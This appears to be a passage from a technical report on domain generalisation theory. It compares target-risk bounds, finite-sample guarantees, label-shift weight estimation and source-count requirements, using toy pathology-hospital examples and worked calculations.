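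Their bounds use *mutual information*, which measures how much one random variable reveals about another. If D is the randomly drawn domain, then I(φ(X); D) is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of one domain's pooled features from the features of all domains combined. For the 0–1 loss, their main bound for the target is

P(R_D(h) − R̄(h) ≥ ε) ≤ (1/ε) [√(I(φ(X); D) / 2) + 2L*],

where L* is the lowest average risk that any function of the features can achieve across all domains.

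The argument resembles the proof of the pooled bound. Let f* be the function that achieves L*. The probability that h and f* disagree differs between one domain and the average by at most the total variation distance, which Pinsker's inequality bounds. The errors of f* contribute 2L*. Together, these terms bound the average gap, and dividing that bound by ε gives a bound on the probability of a gap of at least ε, by Markov's inequality.

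For the sources, they prove that

P(|R_source(h) − R̄(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ (1/ε) [(1/M) Σ_m √(I(W; D_m) / 2) + E|R_D(h) − R̄(h)|],

where R_source is the average source risk and W stands for the trained network's parameters. I(W; D_m) measures how much those parameters reveal about source m. It is at most the sum of what each training update reveals, given the parameters before that update. Matching the distributions of gradients across sources therefore limits I(W; D_m), while matching pooled features limits I(φ(X); D). Dong and colleagues conclude that neither kind of matching is enough alone.

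Neither kind controls L*. L* is described as a measure of label noise, but it also includes disagreement between domains. If two equally likely domains have identical features and opposite labels, L* is 1/2 even when neither domain has any label noise. Feature matching could create that disagreement, just as it can raise the joint error.

Another of their bounds replaces the bracket in the target bound with √(I(φ(X), Y; D) / 2) and needs no L*. The information in features and labels together splits in two ways:

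I(φ(X), Y; D) = I(φ(X); D) + I(Y; D | φ(X)) = I(Y; D) + I(φ(X); D | Y).

They use the first split. The second split is the counterpart of Theorem 6.A, with one term for class frequencies and another for features within classes. If the two toy hospitals with class-conditional shift are equally likely, the true average gap is 0.10. The bound with L* gives 0.71. The joint version, which requires labels from the full range of domains, gives 0.14.

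The journal version of Dong and colleagues' paper appeared in 2025, as did two related papers. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) study how many randomly drawn domains a learner needs to do reasonably well on every domain in a family. In *Moment Alignment*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2025) develop a theory that covers matching both gradients and Hessians, which are matrices of second derivatives.

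### Which form is tighter

The bounds for a fixed target can be compared directly on the 0–1 loss. For the frequency-weighted bound, setting the distance between any two different feature values to 1 makes the Wasserstein distance equal to total variation, and the 0–1 loss then satisfies the Lipschitz condition with Λ = 1. Theorem 6.A uses the true weights. In the last row, tumour makes up half the patches, and the middle term of Phung and colleagues' bound is calculated on the assumption that fold features would have the same label in both domains.

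| Example | Phung and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Same, constants halved | Yeom and colleagues | Theorem 6.A | True target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy hospitals, covariate shift | 1.04 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Toy hospitals, label shift | 1.02 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Toy hospitals, class-conditional shift | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Normal features, frequencies reversed | 2.39 | 1.27 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
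| Folded tissue | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Theorem 6.A is best when only class frequencies change and the learner knows them. Bounds based on pooled features include such a change twice, once in the features and again in the labels given the features. Those bounds still do better than Theorem 6.A on folded tissue, but even there the Hellinger distance is a poor choice because it takes square roots of small probabilities. If 1% of the features disappear, it adds 0.10 to the halved bound, whereas total variation would add 0.01.

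With the same distance and weighted source risk, averaging over classes gives a bound at least as tight as taking the maximum, but it requires the target class frequencies. For two classes, the bound in *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* is never tighter than the older mixture bound with a joint error, because it has the same non-zero terms plus the margin term.

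The bounds of Dong and colleagues don't belong in this ranking because they limit how often a classifier does much worse than average on a randomly drawn target. It can still do far worse on a particular hospital. Theorem 6.A covers that hospital only if someone can bound its Ψ. A Wasserstein bound on cross-entropy loss is also not directly comparable with a bound on the error rate, because the two losses have different scales.

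| Bound | Distance | Aggregation over classes and sources | Label-shift term | What must be known of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 6.A | G-divergence within each class | Maximum over both | Largest error in the importance weights | Class frequencies and a limit on Ψ |
| Phung and colleagues, corrected | Hellinger, pooled features | Classes pooled; sources mixed with chosen weights; maximum over sources for labels | None; compares labels given features | Pooled features and labels given features |
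| Yeom and colleagues | Wasserstein within each class | Average over classes by target frequency; sources pooled | Frequency changes times class losses | Class frequencies and features within each class |
| *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* | HΔH-divergence, inputs | Classes pooled; nearest mixture plus largest difference between sources | None that works; the effect is in the joint error | Inputs and a limit on the joint error |
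| Dong and colleagues, target bound with L* | Kullback–Leibler, pooled features | Classes pooled; average over random domains | None; part of the effect is in L* | That it is an independent draw; limits on I(φ(X); D) and L* across domains |

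## What finite data adds: sampling error and estimated class frequencies

The risks and divergences in Theorem 6.A are those of the true distributions, but a learner has only samples. A classifier may therefore do better on its training examples than on the sources as a whole. The learner also doesn't know the target's class frequencies, so it has to estimate the importance weights, which can introduce further error.

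### Rademacher complexity

Choosing a classifier for its low training error makes that error look better than it is, especially when the choice is wide. *Rademacher complexity* measures how wide the choice is by how well a set of functions F can match random noise. Toss a fair coin for each of n examples Z_k, and let the sign σ_k be 1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then

Rad_n(F) = E sup_{f ∈ F} |(1/n) Σ_k σ_k f(Z_k)|,

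where E averages over both the examples and the coin tosses.

Suppose three examples have feature values 1, 2 and 3, and F contains the functions that are 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. If the signs are +, −, −, a threshold between 1 and 2 selects both minus signs and gives the best possible score for this pattern, 2/3. The best score averages 0.58 over all eight sign patterns. The table compares this set with a smaller and a larger one, assuming no two examples are identical.

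| Functions in F | 3 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only the constant 1 | 0.50 | 0.008 |
| Thresholds on a line | 0.58 | 0.013 |
| All functions with values 0 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.504 |

With more data, the complexity of the first two sets falls towards 0, but the complexity of the third never falls below 1/2, because some function in that set always picks out exactly the examples with the more common sign.

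If all functions in F have values between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function's sample average is within

2 Rad_n(F) + b√(2 log(1/δ) / n)

of its true average. Since this holds for every function at once, it also holds for whichever one the learner picks after seeing the data.

### A guarantee for the trained classifier

Wu and colleagues prove a finite-sample bound, Theorem 6.B, for a training method with three stages. They divide each source's labelled data into three equal parts, one for each stage:

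1. Train a first classifier to minimise the average source risk plus an invariance penalty.
2. Use this classifier and unlabelled target data to estimate the importance weights ŵ.
3. Train the final classifier ĥ = ĝ∘φ̂ to minimise the source risk weighted by ŵ, plus the penalty.

The penalty compares the sources with each other, one class at a time:

Λ(φ) = α/(LM²) Σ_y Σ_{m ≠ m′} D(P̂_m(φ(X) | Y = y), P̂_m′(φ(X) | Y = y)).

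Here P̂_m is the distribution of the sample from source m, D is a distance between distributions, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

The theorem compares ĥ with h_inv, the classifier that has the lowest target risk among those built on conditionally invariant features φ_inv. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T(ĥ) ≤ R_T(h_inv) + Λ(φ_inv) + (2/M) Σ_m max_y |w_m(y) − ŵ_m(y)| + Ψ(φ̂) + max_m [4 Rad_m + 2 b_m √(2 log(M/δ) / n_m)].

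The five error terms are:

- the penalty Λ(φ_inv), as measured on the training sample;
- twice the average error in the weights;
- the divergence Ψ of the features that the method learned;
- a complexity term, where Rad_m is the Rademacher complexity of the weighted errors on source m that the permitted classifiers can make;
- a confidence term, where b_m is the largest true weight for source m and n_m is the number of examples in one of its three parts.

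The proof starts with the target risk of ĥ and reaches that of h_inv in seven steps:

1. Replace the target risk of ĥ by its weighted source risk, using the true weights. By Theorem 6.A, this costs at most Ψ(φ̂).
2. Replace the source distributions by the training samples. This costs half of the complexity and confidence terms.
3. Replace the true weights by ŵ, which costs the average weight error.
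4. Replace ĥ by h_inv. Because ĥ minimises the training risk plus the penalty, its training risk can exceed that of h_inv by at most Λ(φ_inv).
5. Return to the true weights, at the same cost as step 3.
6. Return from the samples to the source distributions, at the same cost as step 2.
7. Return to the target. This costs nothing, because φ_inv is conditionally invariant.

Step 4 assumes that training finds the exact minimum of an objective based on the 0–1 loss. Neural networks are trained by gradient descent on a smoother loss, so the bound needs an extra term for how far they end up from that minimum.

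h_inv can also be a weak benchmark. In the toy hospitals with class-conditional shift, a patch's colour is the only input, and its distribution changes among normal patches, so only constant features are conditionally invariant. h_inv then has a risk of 0.50, while the rule "dark means tumour" has a risk of 0.40. The proof still works if we replace h_inv with any other permitted classifier and add the Ψ of its features in step 7.

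The proof also holds when α = 0. Λ then disappears, and the third stage is weighted training with no penalty. A penalty can therefore improve this bound only by reducing Ψ(φ̂), and the theorem does not establish that reduction.

Wu and colleagues split the data in three to simplify the analysis. The first two parts need to be separate, because the first classifier's confusion rates on its own training data would be misleading. But the proof of Theorem 6.B holds for any estimated weights, including ones based on the same data as the third stage, so the final classifier could train on all the data.

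### How much data the guarantee needs

Suppose there are five sources, each part of the split has 10,000 examples per source, and the largest weight is 2. For 95% confidence, the last term is

2 × 2 × √(2 log(5/0.05) / 10,000) = 0.12.

The guarantee therefore allows for 12 percentage points of extra error before counting any complexity. Even this requires 30,000 labelled examples per source with the three-way split, or 150,000 in all. Reducing the term to 0.01 would require about 1.5 million examples per source in each of the three parts. Doubling the largest weight doubles the term, and it takes four times as much data to offset that.

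Some of the 0.12 comes from the method of proof. Training the final classifier on all 30,000 examples per source would lower it to 0.07. The proof also bounds the sampling error of each source separately. Analysing the sources together would also tighten the bound, because errors in different sources partly cancel in the average. Changing one of the 50,000 examples in the third part changes the average weighted risk by at most 2/50,000. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far such a quantity strays from its mean, then gives a confidence term of 4√(log(20) / 100,000) = 0.02.

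These figures assume independent examples, but the training patches in the tumour benchmark come from only 30 slides, and patches from one slide share its stain and patient. Using the number of patches as the sample size in the formula would make the guarantee look stronger than it is.

For deep networks, the complexity term is the larger problem. If a network can fit any labelling of its training images, it can also produce any pattern of errors on them, so its complexity is at least about 1/2 (last row of the table above). Importance weights don't change this because they average to 1 over the source. The term 4 Rad_m is therefore at least about 2, which makes the bound vacuous. More data doesn't help as long as the network can still fit every labelling.

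Fixing the feature map in advance and training only a linear head greatly narrows the choice of classifier. With ten features and two classes, counting the ways a linear head can split 10,000 points shows that the complexity is at most about 0.13 when all weights are 1. Four times that limit is still 0.50. This calculation does not account for any restriction on the size of the head's coefficients, which could lower the complexity, or for the network's training method, which may favour classifiers that generalise well.

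An analyst can avoid the complexity term when evaluating a trained network by keeping some labelled source examples out of training. The network is then a fixed classifier with respect to those examples, so Theorem 6.A applies with the weighted source risk measured on them. With 10,000 such examples from each of five sources and a largest weight of 2, the sampling error adds only 0.01 at 95% confidence. The weight error and Ψ remain, and extra source data alone does not remove Ψ.

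### The penalty measured from samples

Even perfectly invariant features have a positive measured penalty, because two samples from the same distribution differ by chance. Proposition 7 of Wu and colleagues limits this effect when the distance D in the penalty is the G-divergence. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Λ(φ_inv) ≤ 2α [2 Rad + max_m √(log(2LM/δ) / (2n_m))],

where Rad is the largest complexity, over sources and classes, of the events "the head predicts class k". To prove it, they go from one sample to its own source distribution, then to the other source's distribution, and then to the other sample. The middle step costs nothing because the features are conditionally invariant.

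The formula as printed uses n_m, the total number of examples in source m. But each comparison involves only one class, so the relevant sample size is roughly n_m p_m(y), which is smallest for a rare class in a small source. Wu and colleagues use this per-class count in their appendix to bound a different penalty, based on squared differences between class means.

Suppose folded tissue is a third class and makes up 1% of the patches in each of five sources. With 10,000 examples per source, α = 1 and 95% confidence, the second part of the bound is 0.04 as printed. Using the 100 folded-tissue patches per source instead of all 10,000 examples raises it to 0.36. Since the penalty averages over classes, a more careful calculation gives 0.15, with folded tissue accounting for more than three-quarters of that.

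If two hospitals each supply 100 folds with identical feature distributions, the divergence measured with threshold heads on a single feature still averages about 0.12 by chance. With 5,000 from each, it averages about 0.02. A very flexible head could separate the two samples completely and give a measured divergence of 1. Penalizing the measured divergence can therefore push a network to remove differences that don't exist, particularly in rare classes.

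### Estimating the weights from unlabelled target data

The second stage uses a method that Lipton and colleagues developed for label shift in 2018. It compares how often a classifier predicts each class in the target with its confusion rates on a source. For source m, let

C(i, j) = P_m(h(X) = i, Y = j)

be the share of examples that belong to class j and that h assigns to class i. This is the *confusion matrix*, and labelled source data are enough to estimate it. Let μ(i) = P_T(h(X) = i), which takes only unlabelled target data. If the features are conditionally invariant, then

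μ(i) = Σ_j P_T(h(X) = i | Y = j) p_T(j)
= Σ_j P_m(h(X) = i | Y = j) p_T(j)
= Σ_j C(i, j) w_m(j).

The second line uses invariance, and the third uses p_T(j) = w_m(j) p_m(j). The L equations in L unknown weights have a unique solution, w = C⁻¹μ, whenever C is invertible.

In the toy hospitals with label shift, the classifier labels 42% of target patches "tumour". The equations are

0.45 w(tumour) + 0.15 w(normal) = 0.42,
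0.05 w(tumour) + 0.35 w(normal) = 0.58,

and their solution is 0.4 and 1.6, the true weights.

Sampling error can lead to impossible answers. Suppose a target contains almost no tumour and, by chance, only 29% of its sampled patches are dark. Even a target with no tumour should have 30%, so the equations give tumour a weight of −0.03. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* replaces the matrix inversion with a constrained least-squares problem:

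minimise ½‖μ̂ − Ĉw‖² subject to w ≥ 0 and Σ_y p_m(y) w(y) = 1.

In this example, the solution is 0 for tumour and 2 for normal tissue. But if the target sample is large and the unconstrained weights are still clearly negative, the cause is more likely to be a failure of conditional invariance than chance.

### What spoils the estimated weights

Proposition 8 of Wu and colleagues bounds the error of the weights that come from solving the equations directly. Let s be the smallest singular value of C, which is the least that C can stretch a vector of length 1, and let n_T be the number of unlabelled target examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

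‖w_m − ŵ_m‖ ≤ (2/s) [√L Ψ + √(L log(4L/δ) / (2n_T)) + ‖w_m‖ √(3 log(4L/δ) / n_m)],

as long as n_m is at least 12 log(4L/δ)/s². Here ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length, and Ψ refers to the features of the first classifier. The three terms in brackets come from features that aren't invariant, from sampling the target and from sampling the source. Wu and colleagues write κ for 1/s and call it the condition number, a name that usually means the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, but the proof needs 1/s.

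A poor classifier makes s small. If it predicts "tumour" equally often for tumour and normal patches, its predictions carry no information about class frequencies, and s is 0. A rare class also makes s small, even for a perfect classifier. The table is for two classes with equal accuracy on each, at 95% confidence.

| Accuracy on each class | Frequency of the rarer class | 1/s | Source examples the proposition requires |
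|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2 | 240 |
| 80% | 50% | 3.3 | 680 |
| 55% | 50% | 20 | 24,000 |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 609,000 |

The bound in Proposition 8 is also loose. In the toy label-shift example, with 10,000 source examples and 10,000 target examples, it limits the weight error to 0.60, although the standard error of the larger weight is only about 0.03. Theorem 6.B counts the weight error twice, so using Proposition 8 there adds 1.19 to the theorem's guarantee and makes it vacuous.

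Features that aren't invariant bias the weights however much data there is. With two classes and unlimited data, the exact error is

|ŵ(y) − w(y)| = |d| / [p_m(y) |a − b|],

where a and b are the rates at which the classifier predicts "tumour" for tumour and normal patches in the source, and d is the amount by which class-conditional shift changes its overall rate of predicting "tumour" in the target.

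Under the toy class-conditional shift, the new stain makes more normal patches dark, and the classifier labels 80% of target patches "tumour". The equations treat this as an increase in tumour patches and give weights of 1.67 for tumour and 0.33 for normal, although both true weights are 1. Applying these weights lowers the source risk from 0.20 to 0.13, while the true risk rises to 0.40 on the target.

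Correct weights don't show that the features are invariant, either. When the two normal distributions swap places, the classifier still predicts each class half the time. The equations therefore give weights of 1, which are correct, even though the classifier gets 84.1% of target examples wrong.

Combining Proposition 8 with Theorem 6.B makes Ψ enter the bound twice, once directly and once through the weights, where its coefficient is much larger. For the toy classifier, the combined coefficient is about 20, so the guarantee is already vacuous when Ψ is 0.05 for both feature maps. The coefficient is large partly because Proposition 8 is loose, but even the exact formula divides by both the class frequency and the difference in prediction rates.

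Repeating the procedure with the final classifier instead of the first may not help. Wu and colleagues point out that the final classifier is trained for the target's class frequencies, so it may be less accurate on the source and have a smaller s. It is trained with the same penalty, so there is no reason to expect its features to be more invariant than the first classifier's.

### Generalised label shift

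Ordinary label shift requires the inputs of each class to have the same distribution in both domains, which fails when the source images are computer-generated and the target images are photographs. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* applies the requirement to features instead of inputs. Features satisfy *generalised label shift* if, within each class, they have the same distribution in the source and the target.

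When class frequencies differ between domains, features that satisfy generalised label shift can still allow a perfect classifier in both domains, whereas features with matching pooled distributions cannot. For example, if each input has only one possible label and both domains follow the same labelling rule, the correct label is itself a feature that satisfies generalised label shift.

For any head on such features, the paper proves that

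R_S(h) + R_T(h) ≤ 2 max_y e_S(y).

This follows because each class has the same error in both domains, so neither risk can exceed the largest class error. In the toy label-shift example, the risks are 0.20 and 0.26, and twice the largest class error is 0.60. The paper calls the largest class error the "balanced error rate", a term that more often means the average of the class errors.

Without target labels, a learner can't check generalised label shift directly, but it can check whether the reweighted source features match the pooled target features, as generalised label shift requires. The paper proves that a match also implies generalised label shift if the feature space divides into separate regions, one for each class, and every example in both domains lies in its class's region. This condition depends on target labels too, so separate clusters in the source are not enough.

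Suppose tumour makes up half the source and 20% of the target. A feature map puts source tumour in region A and source normal tissue in region B, but puts target tumour in B and target normal tissue in A. The estimated weights are 1.6 for tumour and 0.4 for normal tissue, the reverse of the true ones. The reweighted source features match the target features exactly and the source risk is 0, but the classifier gets every target example wrong.

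The paper's training method aligns the features and updates the weights after each pass through the data. One of the paper's lemmas shows that once the source risk is 0 and the features match under some set of weights, the next estimate returns the same weights. The procedure is therefore stable at those weights, but in the example they would be wrong. In a digit-recognition experiment where the true weights were known, the estimates moved towards them during training but did not quite reach them.

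### When more source data stops helping

In Theorem 6.B, more source data shrinks the sampling terms but need not shrink Ψ. An upper bound alone can't show whether a better method would avoid this limit. In *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, Chen and Feng (2026) prove that no method can avoid it in one model. They study two classes and one source, with labelled data from both domains, and give the whole source a single weight.

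In their model, the source's signal about the label has a part of strength s that agrees with the target's and a remainder of size at most τ that may point elsewhere. (This s is unrelated to the singular value above.) With n target examples and N source examples, the lowest worst-case excess error that any method can guarantee is of order

1 / [n + N s² / (1 + Nτ²)].

The excess error is the target error minus the best possible target error. If s is 0.5 and τ is 0.05, 400 source examples are worth about 50 target examples, up to a constant factor, and 10,000 are worth about 96. No number of source examples is worth more than 100 target examples, because more source data gives a better estimate of the source but doesn't identify which of several possible targets goes with it.

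Chen and Feng also calculate exactly how much target error a given training error allows. They measure excess hinge loss (hinge loss is the usual loss for support vector machines) on the weighted mixture of source and target. In one example, the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and in the target the probability of the first class exceeds that of the second by x/4. For one source the difference is 3x/4, and for another it is −x/8. Mixing the target equally with either source leaves the best classifier unchanged, but an excess loss of 0.05 on the mixture allows a target excess of at most 0.025 with the first source and up to 0.20 with the second. In the mixture with the second source, the difference between the class probabilities is only a quarter of what it is in the target, so each mistake adds four times as much excess loss on the target as on the mixture.

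Weighting by class avoids this conversion when the features are conditionally invariant and the weights are correct, because every classifier's weighted source risk then equals its target risk. Reweighting may not be enough when the source labels are systematically opposite to the target's. For this case, Chen and Feng study Gaussian-kernel support vector machines that keep the original labels and use non-negative weights. If the target sample is at most half the size of the source sample, the worst-case excess error of these machines is exponentially larger than that of the best method.

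### Without any target data

Domain generalisation provides no target predictions to put into the matching equations. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* leaves this case to future work. One option is to assume a range for the class frequencies. If a pathologist expects tumour in 10% to 40% of patches, and the features are conditionally invariant, the toy classifier's target risk lies between 0.22 and 0.28. Without such a range, the upper limit is the largest class error, 0.30. A nonzero Ψ adds to the upper limit in either case.

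The learner can also bound the *class-balanced error*, the unweighted average of the class errors. Its weights, 1/(L p_m(y)), depend only on source frequencies, and the proof of Theorem 6.A shows that the target's class-balanced error is at most the sources' average plus Ψ. In the toy example with label shift, the class-balanced error is 0.20 in both domains, but the target risk is 0.26. Multiplying the class-balanced error by the number of classes and the largest target class frequency gives an upper bound on the target risk. If no class makes up more than 80% of the target in this example, the bound is 2 × 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.32.

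Rare classes are a problem here too. When folds are one of three classes and make up 1% of each source, their weight is 33, and the confidence term of 0.12 from earlier rises to about 2. For a classifier that is already trained, it is better to estimate each class's error separately on held-out data. With 100 held-out folds, the measured error on folds is at most 0.12 too low at 95% confidence, which adds at most 0.04 to the class-balanced error because folds are one of three equally weighted classes.

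## From agreement among the sources to an unseen target

Theorem 6.A needs a limit on Ψ, which the learner cannot estimate without target labels. What it can estimate, and reduce by training, is the *source-to-source divergence*

κ = max_{m, m′, y} D_G(P_m(φ(X) | Y = y), P_m′(φ(X) | Y = y)),

the largest class-conditional divergence between any two sources. Training for invariance lowers κ in the hope that Ψ falls with it. Wu and colleagues state the hope openly: features that agree within each class across varied sources will probably agree in the target too.

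The triangle inequality shows how much of this is automatic. Two sources that are each within Ψ of the target are within 2Ψ of each other. For the other direction, take the divergence between the target and its nearest source for each class, and let η be the largest of these values over classes. Then

κ/2 ≤ Ψ ≤ κ + η.

If κ is large, Ψ must therefore be large too, but a small κ doesn't guarantee a small Ψ unless η is also small, and η depends on the target. If three source hospitals own the same model of scanner, the sharpness of their images may have the same distribution within each class, in which case κ is 0 for a feature map that measures sharpness. If the target is a fourth hospital whose scanner is so blurry that some head can separate its patches from all the others, η and Ψ are both 1.

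### A target close to one of the sources

One way to limit η is to assume that the raw inputs of each class are close to those in some source. Shui and colleagues assume that, for every class, the nearest source is within ε of the target in total variation. They also allow the feature map to be random: it sends an input x to a feature drawn from a distribution Q(· | x). The *Dobrushin coefficient* of such a map is the largest distance between the feature distributions of any two inputs,

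ρ = sup_{x, x′} d_TV(Q(· | x), Q(· | x′)).

Let B_T(h) and B_m(h) be the class-balanced errors on the target and on source m, and measure κ in total variation. Their Theorem 3.1 is

B_T(h) ≤ (1/M) Σ_m B_m(h) + κ + ρε.

The proof applies the triangle inequality to one class at a time:

1. Let s be the source nearest to the target for class y. The target's error on the class exceeds the error in s by at most the distance between their feature distributions.
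2. The error in s exceeds the error in any source m by at most κ. Averaging over m brings in the average source error.
3. The input distributions in s and the target have a shared part and two remainders, each of mass at most ε. The shared part produces the same features in both domains. The features of the remainders are at most ρ apart, because no two inputs have feature distributions further apart than that. The distance in step 1 is therefore at most ρε.
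4. Averaging over classes gives the theorem.

The same steps give Ψ ≤ κ + ρε, so this theorem is the class-balanced form of Theorem 6.A with this bound substituted for Ψ. The theorem is slightly loose because one of the M sources in step 2 is s itself, so κ could be multiplied by (M − 1)/M.

### What the smoothness term can do

Shui and colleagues interpret ρ as a measure of how smooth the feature map is. They conclude that training should favour smooth maps as well as invariant ones, because the learner can control ρ but not ε.

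The theorem does not support this conclusion for an ordinary neural network. Such a network is deterministic, so it sends each input to a single point, and point masses at two different points are at total variation distance 1. So ρ is 0 for a constant map and 1 for any other deterministic map, however smooth. When ρ is 1, the bound is the average source error plus κ + ε, which has no term for smoothness.

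Noise changes this. Suppose the map adds normal noise with standard deviation σ in every direction to φ(x), and let r be the largest distance between φ(x) and φ(x′), divided by σ. Then ρ = 2N(r/2) − 1, where N is the standard normal distribution function. A smoother φ has a smaller r, because r is at most the Lipschitz constant of φ times the largest distance between two inputs, divided by σ. (The printed version of this result, Lemma 2, also divides the exponent in its formula by the number of feature dimensions, which makes it false. With 100 dimensions and r = 1, it limits ρ to 0.05, while the true value is 0.38.)

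But noise that hides the differences between domains also hides the differences between classes. With two classes, their feature distributions are at most ρ apart, so every head has a class-balanced error of at least (1 − ρ)/2 on every source. The table shows how this affects the bound when ε is 0.30.

| r | ρ | Lowest possible source error | Lowest possible bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
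| 1 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

In general, the bound for two classes is at least (1 − ρ)/2 + ρε, which is never below the smaller of ε and 1/2. Reducing ρ can still help a particular classifier whose source error is well above the minimum, but it cannot make the bound small when ε is large. Images probably have a large ε, since the ten pathology models mentioned at the start of this report all encoded the medical centre strongly, which is possible only if images from different centres are easy to tell apart.

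### Perfect agreement with an error left over

Shui and colleagues also give a one-dimensional example in which the sources agree perfectly after the feature map, but the target error is still positive. The first source covers inputs from 0 to 2, and the second covers 3 to 5. The inputs are assumed to be uniform. Their feature map jumps at x = 4, and the classifier predicts "positive" when the feature is below 1. The last column adds a continuous feature map for comparison.

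| Inputs | Class | Feature, their map | Feature, continuous map |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source, 0 to 1 | Positive | x | x |
| First source, 1 to 2 | Negative | x | x |
| Second source, 3 to 4 | Negative | x − 2 | 5 − x |
| Second source, 4 to 5 | Positive | 5 − x | 5 − x |

With either map, the features in both sources are uniform between 0 and 1 for positive examples and between 1 and 2 for negative examples, so κ and the source error are both 0.

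Now let the target be the second source moved 0.1 to the left, which puts each class at distance 0.1 from that source. Suppose their map continues as x − 2 just below 3. It gives the negative examples between 2.9 and 3 features below 1, and the positive examples between 3.9 and 4 features close to 2. The classifier gets both groups wrong, so the target error is 0.1. The theorem's bound is 0 + 0 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, which equals the target error.

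If the continuous map stays at 2 between the two sources, it classifies the first group correctly and has a target error of 0.05. No classifier that is perfect on the second source can do better, because the remaining errors fall where that source has only negative examples. The example supports the intuition that smoother maps extend better to new inputs, but the theorem doesn't explain the difference, because it gives 0.1 for both maps.

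### Sources that vary in every direction the target can

Even when the target is far from every source, invariance can still hold on the target if it changes in the same ways as the sources do. Wu and colleagues prove this for their anticausal model with normal noise. For each class, let v_m be the shift of the mean from source 1 to source m, so v_1 = 0, and let v_T be the shift from source 1 to the target. All the shifts lie in a d-dimensional space, where d may be much smaller than the input dimension.

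The feature map is linear, φ(x) = Ax + b. For each class, Π is the average squared difference between the feature mean in source 1 and that in each other source, measured in standard deviations of the feature noise. Labelled source data are enough to estimate Π, and penalizing differences between sources in the feature mean of each class reduces it.

The condition that brings in the target is that, for some number ζ, every direction u and every source m,

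[u · (v_T − v_m)]² ≤ ζ × (1/(M − 1)) Σ_{k=2}^{M} (u · v_k)².

In words, the target may differ from a source along a direction only if the sources differ from one another along it, and ζ says by how much more. Proposition 9 then states that

Ψ² ≤ 2 max_y ζ_y Π_y.

The features of a class in the target and in source m are normal with the same covariance. The condition bounds the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations, by ζΠ. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation, which is at least as large as the G-divergence. Without slack, this argument gives Ψ ≤ ½√(ζΠ), so the proposition's bound on Ψ² is eight times as large as necessary.

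A small example shows how large ζ can be. Tumour patches have two features that can shift, colour and sharpness, both with noise variance 1. Relative to source A, source B shifts colour by 1 and source C shifts sharpness by 0.1. The target shifts sharpness by 1. For a feature map that uses only sharpness, κ is 0.04 and Ψ is 0.38. The smallest valid ζ is 202, because sharpness varies much less among the sources than it does between the sources and the target. The tighter form of the bound gives 0.50, and the published form exceeds 1.

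If source C had not shifted sharpness, κ would be 0, Ψ would still be 0.38, and no finite ζ would satisfy the condition. A finite ζ exists exactly when the target's shift is a combination of the sources' shifts. In that case, perfect agreement among the sources carries over to the target, because a linear map that cancels every source shift also cancels all their combinations.

Wu and colleagues remark that one can check conditional invariance among the sources, and that it extends to the target if one assumes that some features are conditionally invariant across all the domains. That assumption is too weak, because it has to cover the features that the trained map uses. For example, the shape of cell nuclei may be conditionally invariant across all the domains while the map relies on sharpness, which is conditionally invariant only among the sources.

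### How many sources this takes

With M sources there are M − 1 shift vectors for each class, so spanning d dimensions takes at least d + 1 sources. Lemma 17 of Wu and colleagues gives a number of sources that is enough when the shifts are random and normally distributed, with equal variance in every direction. The table uses two classes, 95% confidence and a value of 2 for the lemma's free constant.

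| Dimensions of the shifts | Fewest sources that can span them | Sources that satisfy Lemma 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33 |
| 10 | 11 | 76 |
| 100 | 101 | 337 |

Both counts grow in proportion to d once d is large. Most benchmarks have fewer sources than this; the tumour benchmark, for example, has three training hospitals.

Having too few sources matters because training uses those same sources to choose the feature map. Suppose hospitals can differ along ten independent dimensions, each with the same variance as the noise, and that both classes shift together. The differences among three hospitals span only two dimensions, so the hospitals agree exactly in the other eight. A map that uses one of those eight has a κ of 0, but its average Ψ over random targets is 0.30. A penalty on κ cannot distinguish this map from one based on a feature that never shifts.

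Even with enough sources, approximate agreement among them guarantees little about agreement with the target. The lemma guarantees only that ζ is at most of order M + log M. An earlier line of its proof has d in place of M, which gives a tighter bound when the sources far outnumber the dimensions. If ζ is 100, keeping Ψ to at most 0.05 requires each class's means in different sources to be typically within 0.01 standard deviations of each other. Measuring a difference that small takes about 20,000 examples of each class from each source.

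### A logarithmic number of sources

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, prove that far fewer sources can be enough in a different model. Their model has two equally frequent classes. Within each class, some features have the same normal distribution in every domain, while d_s *spurious* features have means and covariances that vary across domains. The learner observes an unknown linear mixture of all the features.

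In each round, the algorithm takes a fresh group of sources, looks for the largest set of feature dimensions on which those sources have matching second moments within each class, and discards the rest. After the last round, it trains a linear classifier on the remaining, invariant dimensions. With high probability, it finds the best invariant classifier after a number of rounds proportional to log d_s.

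A rough count of equations shows why reducing the dimension in stages requires fewer sources. Matching covariances on k dimensions gives about k² equations per source, and choosing the k dimensions out of d involves about kd unknowns, so the learner needs more than d/k sources. Going directly from 1,000 dimensions to 3 would take more than 333 sources, while going from 1,000 to 500 takes only a few, as does each later halving.

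The total number of sources is closer to (log d_s)² than to the claimed log d_s, because the number of sources per round in the proof also grows with log d_s. This is still far below d_s when d_s is large.

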